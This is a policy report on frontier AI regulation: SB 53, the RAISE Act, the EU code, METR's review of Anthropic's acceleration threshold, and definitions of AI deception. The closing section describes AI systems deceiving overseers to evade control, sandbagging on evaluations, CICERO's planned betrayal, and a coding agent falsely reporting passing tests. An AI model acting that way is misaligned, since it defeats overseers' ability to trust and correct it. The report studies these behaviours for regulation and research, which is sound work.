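Wiener noticed the tension, saying in a statement on a California State Senate page that Newsom was complaining that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In the joint release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a gamble with public safety and blamed the technology industry's influence. Wiener said in the release that companies now faced only voluntary commitments, which nobody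 could enforce.

None of them directly answered the point about high-risk settings. Wiener came closer in earlier letters, explaining that the bill dealt only with catastrophic harm and did not regulate the makers of applications. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) also defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exempt models that existing tests had shown could not cause such harm.

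For the harms in this bill, the sponsors had the stronger argument about deployment settings. An attacker can target a hospital's network with an ordinary chatbot that no company has deployed in a high-risk environment. The complaint about basic functions is also weak, because the developer would have assessed the model before release and reviewed its safeguards once a year, not each time a customer summarised an email.

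Newsom was right about small models. The bill's threshold was about 270,000 times the computation that RoseTTAFold used. This is a reason to add a rule for specialised tools, but it does little to justify having no rule for large models. Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

Later writers tried to apply each approach to different problems. Kevin Frazier's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, proposes leaving familiar harms such as discrimination mostly to existing law and writing new rules for AI capabilities that let people do what had been impossible or impractical. Frazier concedes that some cases, such as AI that infers a pregnancy from someone's purchases, are hard to classify.

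### Borrowing from the pathogen rules

Several proposals took their triggers from biology or computer security.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | When | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Research on generative AI that fits adapted DURC categories | During development | Independent tests, published with the model; watermarks; shared responsibility |
| Pannu and colleagues | A biological model passing a preset score on a dangerous capability | Before deployment | Restricted access, removal of dangerous knowledge, or government review |
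| Coordinated disclosure | Anyone finding evidence of a dangerous capability | At any time | A report to a government office, which alerts the agencies able to respond |
| Moulange and colleagues | An experiment that would produce risky training data | Before the experiment | Dual-use review |

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote the seven DURC categories for language models. They replaced the category of disrupting immunity with outpacing countermeasures such as fact-checking software, and the category of making a host population more susceptible with society's growing reliance on AI-generated text. For altered host range, they pointed out that more people can misuse models when the models are cheap.

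The translation to AI is loose, since it treats a growing number of attackers as the equivalent of a virus's hosts, who are its victims. Society's reliance on AI text is a real concern, but no test of a single model could detect it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research in general should count as DURC. A regulator can't use a trigger that covers a whole field to decide which project to examine first, and the 2012 policy avoided that problem only by listing agents and including the word "directly". Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other limits, including vague terms and bureaucracy, and think much of the proposal's value lies in making politicians take the technology seriously.

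In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues apply the categories literally, to AI models used in biology. One co-author, Thomas Inglesby, had criticised the H5N1 experiments. The group would test whether a model can do something dangerous with any pathogen, such as design viral variants that escape immunity, rather than whether it knows about a listed pathogen. Designing such variants was the only one of the paper's example capabilities that researchers had fully achieved and validated. The group would give priority to capabilities that could help cause a pandemic.

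Their trigger also requires a numerical threshold, set in advance and tied to a response. They cite the example of the AI developer Anthropic, whose threshold at the time appeared to be a 25% gain in accuracy on advanced questions about bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. A model that designs genetic sequences needs a different test because it can't answer questions in English. The surest test would be to build the virus it designed, but that could itself cause an accident. The US government therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the same skill with less danger.

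Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it. In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a version for dangerous AI capabilities. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells a new government coordinating office, and agencies use the model to find and repair the infrastructure's flaws before an adversary builds a similar model. Reporting capabilities once they are discovered suits emergent ones, because nobody needs to have predicted them. But the system fails if the finder doesn't report, and a company may stay quiet to protect its trade secrets or reputation. The proposal therefore combines the new office with stronger reporting duties and legal protection for people who report.

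### Reviewing an experiment and testing a model

All these proposals assume that AI resembles pathogen research closely enough for the same rules to work. The most obvious difference is that a board can prevent a virus from ever existing by rejecting an experiment, whereas a developer usually finds out what a model can do by training it, and by then a thief could copy it.

However, regulators have less need to rely on forecasts alone when an AI model can be tested after training. Officials and virologists argued for years about what the Wuhan chimeras could reasonably have been expected to do, but a tester can give a model the same task a thousand times, and another team can repeat the test. Regulators can use a forecast, such as one based on planned computation, to require early precautions against theft, and wait for test results before restricting a release.

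The Wuhan grant set a tenfold limit on growth but did not define how to measure it or set a deadline for reporting. To avoid the same gaps, a threshold for an AI model needs to specify the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the reporting deadline. Developers can also test copies saved during training, which gives them a chance to stop before the model is finished. SB 1047 required a test plan before training began but left most of the plan's content to the developer.

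Prior review still works in its original form for some of the data that models learn from, because a committee can examine a proposed experiment before anyone collects the data. Moulange and colleagues suggest extending this review to laboratory experiments that measure, for instance, how transmissible different viruses are, if the results could be used to train a dangerous design tool.

### Public grants and private money

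The pathogen rules are mostly conditions on federal funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the main AI developers do not depend on government money, so threatening to withdraw a grant would have little effect on them. The pathogen rules had the same weakness on a smaller scale, as Boston University's self-funded work on a hybrid coronavirus showed.

A government has to regulate private developers in some other way. Biden's order relied on emergency-style industrial powers and lasted only until the next president revoked it. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, just as the EU's law applies to companies that want European customers. Controlling access to a large market probably gives a government more influence over developers than offering grants does, but it usually requires a statute.

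Funding conditions could still work for specialised biology tools, since academic laboratories build many of them. Moulange and colleagues suggest that governments could offer these laboratories computing power if they follow safe practices.

Independent review matters even more for AI than for dual-use research. NIAID screened experiments it wanted to fund, but a company that has spent more than $100 million on a model has a much larger stake in the result of its own review. Few companies have spent that much, so a regulator with enough staff could retest every covered model. Random audits, like those in the 2026 pathogen policy, would better suit the many small developers of biological tools.

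### Changes after release

A rule for AI models has to consider how developers release them. A laboratory can destroy its samples if an experiment goes wrong, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can alter it. Moulange and colleagues report that users could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, by deleting one line of code. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model, whereas *Science* and *Nature* had no such control over the H5N1 papers once they had printed them.

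The American drafters saw part of this problem. Under the order, a model's safeguards did not affect its classification. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess what might happen after "post-training modifications", which included further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. Similarly, under the 2024 pathogen policy, a pathogen counted as enhanced regardless of the pathogen it was made from. In both cases, reviewers have to look at the altered version. But a virologist plans one alteration at a time, while the developer of an open model would have to anticipate changes by thousands of strangers. Opponents had reason to worry about liability for such changes, although the bill required only reasonable care.

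Approving each project once therefore doesn't work well for AI, while the duty to report unexpected results becomes more important. A laboratory scientist who sees such a result can stop the work, but reporting one in an open model comes too late for that. The best argument for coordinated disclosure is that it mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

An AI model can also have far more users than a pathogen laboratory has staff, and the laboratory's managers can check every employee. Suppose 100 million people each send a model five requests a day, and one request in a million seeks help with a serious attack. A filter that stops 99% of those 500 daily attack requests still lets through five a day, or about 1,800 a year.

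### Weighing benefits against risks

The P3CO reviewers had to decide whether a project's benefits justified its risks. The dispute over Gryphon's study showed that this is hard even for one experiment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that it is harder for a generative model, because nobody designed it for a specific purpose. Its benefits range from homework help to drug discovery, and a reviewer who weighed all of them against one danger would almost always approve the model.

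A more useful P3CO question is whether a safer method could achieve the same end. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms, left some concerning data out of its training. A reviewer could ask how much useful biological ability the model lost and how much dangerous ability it still has. The answers would apply only to the version tested, because anyone with the published weights and the missing data could try to train the dangerous ability back in.

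## 2025 and 2026: capability thresholds in force

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own method of deciding when a model is dangerous and to follow it. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model. New York has adopted nearly the same text, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding.

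| Instrument | What starts the duty | Who measures capability | Who learns the result | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer, against thresholds it sets | The public, in summary; a state office for incidents and internal use | Whatever the developer's framework requires; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
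| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The public, in summary; a new state office | The same, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signing the code and having a model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The Commission's AI Office; the public sees summaries at most | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable; fines under the AI Act |
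| Companies' own frameworks | The company's decision | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | Whoever the company chooses, unless a law requires more | The safeguards the framework lists |

The two state laws use computation and revenue to decide which companies they cover, and the EU relies mainly on computation. A model's capabilities matter later, when a covered company tests the model against thresholds that the company wrote.

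### California's SB 53

The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has started training a general model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The duties can therefore begin before training ends. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it exceeds the threshold. The count excludes operations used for reasoning when the model responds to users.

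Every frontier developer must publish a short notice with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The legislature itself defined that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

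But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds. One company could act when its model makes novices somewhat better at answering questions about bioweapons, another only when its model can guide a novice through every step of making one, and both would comply. A company can also move its threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, a cautious company has a reason to promise little.

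Companies with similar thresholds could still reach different conclusions by choosing different tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised study of 153 novices in which access to language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. In another study, which used only computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with just the internet. A developer could honestly cite the first study as evidence that its model was below the threshold, while a critic could cite the second to argue the opposite.

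Chan and colleagues say that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistent boundaries for dangerous capabilities. They want duties tied to capability across all of biological AI, including the specialised tools that California's SB 53 leaves out. Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded some viral data from its training, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 2% of the law's threshold. Researchers later trained it on 110 viruses that infect people, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

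A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not give the office power to stop a release.

### New York's version

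Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She objected that the bill, as first passed, would have imposed obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought in most of California's wording.

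The amendments also weakened the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that revenue replaced computation as the test for a "large" developer, and that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law also lost a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

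The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept some stricter terms. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs, though the statement covers the company's owners and contacts rather than its models' capabilities.

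The most important difference may be that the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. For instance, it could ask developers to describe their thresholds in a common format so that officials could compare companies. California's emergency office has no such general power.

### The EU code's safety chapter

The EU code of practice dates from July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, and Meta did not sign it in 2025. Developers that don't sign must show the AI Office in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

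Signatories also write their own thresholds, but with less freedom than companies have in California. They must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one their model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. These forecasts help a regulator because a company that expects to cross a tier in six months can start on the safeguards now.

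A signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find qualified evaluators. It must send the AI Office a detailed report by the time it releases the model, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. The company therefore makes the first judgement, as NIAID did with the pathogen experiments it wanted to fund. But the AI Office sees the company's reasoning, and its fines can be much larger than California's. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the AI Office's 3% maximum is $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

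### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

These laws copied a practice the companies had started. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. All three match safeguards to levels of capability. In OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, a model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development too.

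The frameworks were limited because they were voluntary. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 has made the commitments in such frameworks enforceable while they are in effect, but a company can still rewrite them.

The frameworks also cover a danger that neither state law names directly, which is that AI might greatly speed up AI research. If it did, models could acquire dangerous abilities faster than developers and governments could prepare for them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such a speed-up, whether the company observes it or expects it.

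### A threshold met in November 2026

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model Claude Opus 4.6. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all the work.

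By August, Anthropic was reporting a large speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's next risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

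METR had a good argument that "roughly two" would have been more informative, because no measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could also have answered that its best estimate was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

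METR published that review on November 5 with the results of a larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked without payment at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

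Other analyses gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

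A faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval. If only AI's contribution counts, the published figures don't show whether it had reached a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already.

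On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

If the trigger had depended only on observation, Anthropic and METR might have argued for months about the difference between 1.7 and 2. The expectation test avoided that, and Anthropic gave a positive answer even though it had the most to lose from one. Outside scrutiny may have helped, since the announcement came five days after METR's reports, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Neither state's law attaches its own consequence to this threshold. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow a policy that Anthropic wrote.

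### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

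Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark analysis, which is the weaker part of the case. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting whether research will keep speeding up. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have no way to choose among them.

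Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect, much as publishing the H5N1 methods might have helped an attacker. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

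SB 53 does not solve this problem. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The state receives confidential summaries about internal use, but the two versions of the August report show how much a summary can leave out. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let people with no commercial stake in the evidence see all of it.

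### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three plans that were more ambitious, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The two bills differ in when the government would act. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could block a model only if they found it dangerous. That keeps the rules flexible but makes it hard for a developer to know in advance what they would block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a planned release would start the review even if no one suspected a danger. However, approval at release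 would come too late for the problem METR studied, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach such models by placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably read what METR had to redact. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit needs an agreed way to measure growth, and METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysts' choices. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at twice the earlier pace, developers would by then have made progress that used to take three years.

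### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating developers instead of trying to choose the right models to regulate. Its sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

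Their case against computation thresholds starts with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. The model performed better by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They add that lawyers could argue over whether training includes the computation lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier copy, or the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

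They also object to using dangerous capabilities directly as the trigger, because a developer that comes under the law only when it finds such a capability has a reason not to look for one. These capabilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

A rule about the company avoids both problems, because a developer can't escape it by neglecting its tests. It can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a company letting a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or running hundreds of small models as a team. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

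Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their answer is convincing, and SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue.

One objection is that the rule would miss small developers. If cheap models could one day help many people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good solution. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, and that governments should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

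Their trigger also depends on purpose more than it first appears, because it counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making a model broadly capable. Accountants would have to decide which projects had that aim. A company might describe $300 million of work as improving a coding product, while a regulator might consider it general research. These disputes would matter only for companies close to the limit, which is an advantage over arguing about every model.

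SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers based on how much computation they use to train a model, and their revenue determines how extensive their duties are. Many of those duties concern the company's conduct, including its security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such hybrids and think one could be a sensible intermediate step.

### What compliance costs

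Few estimates exist of what these laws cost frontier developers, and the best-known figures concern the EU's use-based rules. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, or about 4%. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation put the AI Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the study the Commission had used disputed the €31 billion figure, partly because most AI systems would not be high-risk. Both estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

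Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws can cost more in total than rules for a few developers, because they cover so many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They don't give a figure for the cost. A court might well have rejected so broad a reading of the bill, but the employer would still have needed a lawyer's advice on whether the requirement applied.

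For the frontier laws, the METR investigation provides one measure of the burden of oversight, although no law required the investigation. It took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a person-year of work. That is small for a company that spends billions, but METR bore the cost, and the figure excludes the time Anthropic's employees spent gathering data and deciding what to redact. New York's charges will eventually provide a second figure, because large developers must share the whole cost of administering the act pro rata.

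The best argument for the exemption in the two state laws is that much of the cost of writing a framework and testing a model is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance took 20 people at $500,000 each (both figures are guesses), it would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and 0.02% for one a hundred times larger.

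The exemption reduces safety somewhat. A company with $490 million in revenue could train a model as capable as a large developer's, using the same 2 × 10^26 operations, without needing a framework, a published risk assessment or a report on internal use. It would still have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but in both states only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. Revenue is also a poor guide to resources. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing counts as small under SB 53, while the $1 billion spending test would cover it.

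California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

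## Since 2023: defining deception in law and research

President Biden's 2023 executive order, California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice all mention deception by AI models. The order is about what a model could do, SB 53 is about what it has done, and the code covers both, so whether a developer's model counts as deceptive would have a different answer under each.

### What each legal text requires

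The order's list of dangerous abilities, as published in the Federal Register, included "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". An official would have had to show that the model had this ability or could easily acquire it, but not that it had ever deceived anyone. Skill at lying to customers would not have met this clause, because the deception had to help the model evade human control or oversight.

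The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report incidents in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This requirement applies only if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute defines catastrophic risk but not "deceptive techniques" or "materially". It is also unclear whether "to subvert" refers to a purpose or only to a result. If it refers to a purpose, the state would need some account of what a model intends.

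*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The deception clause has no such limit, so deception is the only one of the four kinds that can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt.

The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The code lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity, and signatories must consider both as possible sources of systemic risk. This duty applies even without proof that a model has deceived anyone. The code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", or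 state invented facts, as a separate propensity, which suggests that it doesn't treat ordinary error as deception. But the glossary doesn't mention intent, so an error that a model repeats to everyone could meet the definition.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the AI Act also prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market.

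### Systematic false beliefs

Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. Starace and colleagues cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

The EU glossary's definition closely resembles the one in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which describes deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". The paper's definition deliberately does not require the AI system to have beliefs or intent, because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have either, and the harm to the people misled is the same regardless. An evaluator looks for a regular pattern of causing false beliefs that makes sense as a way to achieve something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

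Their best example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and tried to make honest. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it if anyone invaded there. Because the plan came first, a change of mind cannot explain the promise.

The definition also covers much weaker cases. Park and colleagues include chatbots that repeat popular myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because their training rewarded imitating human text, not telling the truth. Few people would call a person who repeated that myth deceptive. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intention aside but requires that the false belief benefit the system.

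Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers Park's definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. Suppose a program flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it reports having done so. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't report it, which looks like deceit. But it reports trades it never made just as often, so it isn't producing false reports because of their effect. Park and colleagues could answer that a coin promotes no outcome and so falls outside their definition. An evaluator who saw only the concealed trades would still mistake the program for a deceptive one, which is a good reason to count false reports of trading as well as concealed trades.

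### Belief and intention without mind-reading

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept belief and intention in their 2023 definition but described both in terms of behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player observes, what each decides, and how the payoffs depend on those decisions. Player S deceives player T about a proposition φ if:

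1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A player believes φ if it acts as though it had seen that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that φ was false. A player intends an outcome if it chose its policy to get that outcome. The test is whether it would switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat. T sees what S does and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak S that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends instead, T believes it is strong and doesn't attack, so S gets 2.

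Defending while weak meets all three conditions. A weak S would prefer to retreat and collect 3 points if T were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T has a false belief. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on being strong, and by this definition it does not believe that it is strong.

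That last step implies that an AI agent that reports "done" whether or not it finished the work does not believe the report, even if nothing inside it represents the report as false. The definition therefore covers indifference to the truth as well as knowing falsehood, provided the agent makes the report to influence the supervisor. It also covers misleading statements that are literally true.

Sahbane and colleagues' program checked every possible situation in two tiny games, and they acknowledge that this might become intractable in realistic ones. Nobody can write out the payoffs of a commercial language model, but an auditor could approximate the test of intention by telling an agent that the supervisor will accept its work whatever happens and checking whether it stops making false reports.

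### Lying as a narrower target

Other researchers study lies, which are easier to label. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, with the intent that somebody accept it as true. They treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. A model that is consistently wrong therefore counts as inaccurate but honest. They build the intent into their test scenarios rather than measuring it separately, and they exclude lies of omission.

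*Telling FIBS* (2026) drops intent and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts several kinds of evidence for belief. The simplest is evidence in the conversation, because a reader can then determine what the model believes from the transcript, without examining the model's internals. The drawback is that this definition excludes statements that are true but misleading.

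Shkolnikov gives a reason to prefer such evidence to a confession. If a model is asked to choose a secret number from 1 to 10, and all randomness is removed until it reveals the number, repeated runs can still give different numbers. The runs were identical until the last reply, so the model cannot have settled on a number earlier. Similarly, an agent that admits "I knew the tests had failed" is answering a new question, and its answer may not describe what happened when it wrote the report. Ren's method suits stable facts, such as a country's poverty rate, better than events in the middle of a task.

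### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on the same examples:

- **Bluff:** a poker program with a weak hand bets heavily, and its opponent folds.
- **Fiction:** a user asks for a story, and a doctor in the story says that fruit juice cures malaria.
- **Confident error:** a chatbot gives the wrong date for a tax deadline, and gives the same date however the user asks.
- **False report:** a coding agent tells its supervisor that all the tests passed, although its log shows that two failed.

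| Definition | Bluff | Fiction | Confident error | False report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Only if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| EU code | If systematic | No | If systematic | If systematic |
| Park and colleagues | If systematic | No | Only as part of a pattern, such as repeating myths | If part of a pattern |
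| Ward and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the agent made it to influence the supervisor |
| Ren and colleagues (lying) | No, because a bet is not a statement | No | No | Yes, if the agent meant the supervisor to accept it |
| *Telling FIBS* (knowing falsehood) | No, for the same reason | Depends on whether the doctor's line counts as the model's assertion | No | Yes |

The order of 2023 has no row because none of these events had to happen for a model to meet it.

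Bluffing in poker is deceptive but harmless, since the players agree to be bluffed. Definitions of deception that include it match the ordinary meaning of the word but cover behaviour that no regulator needs to stop.

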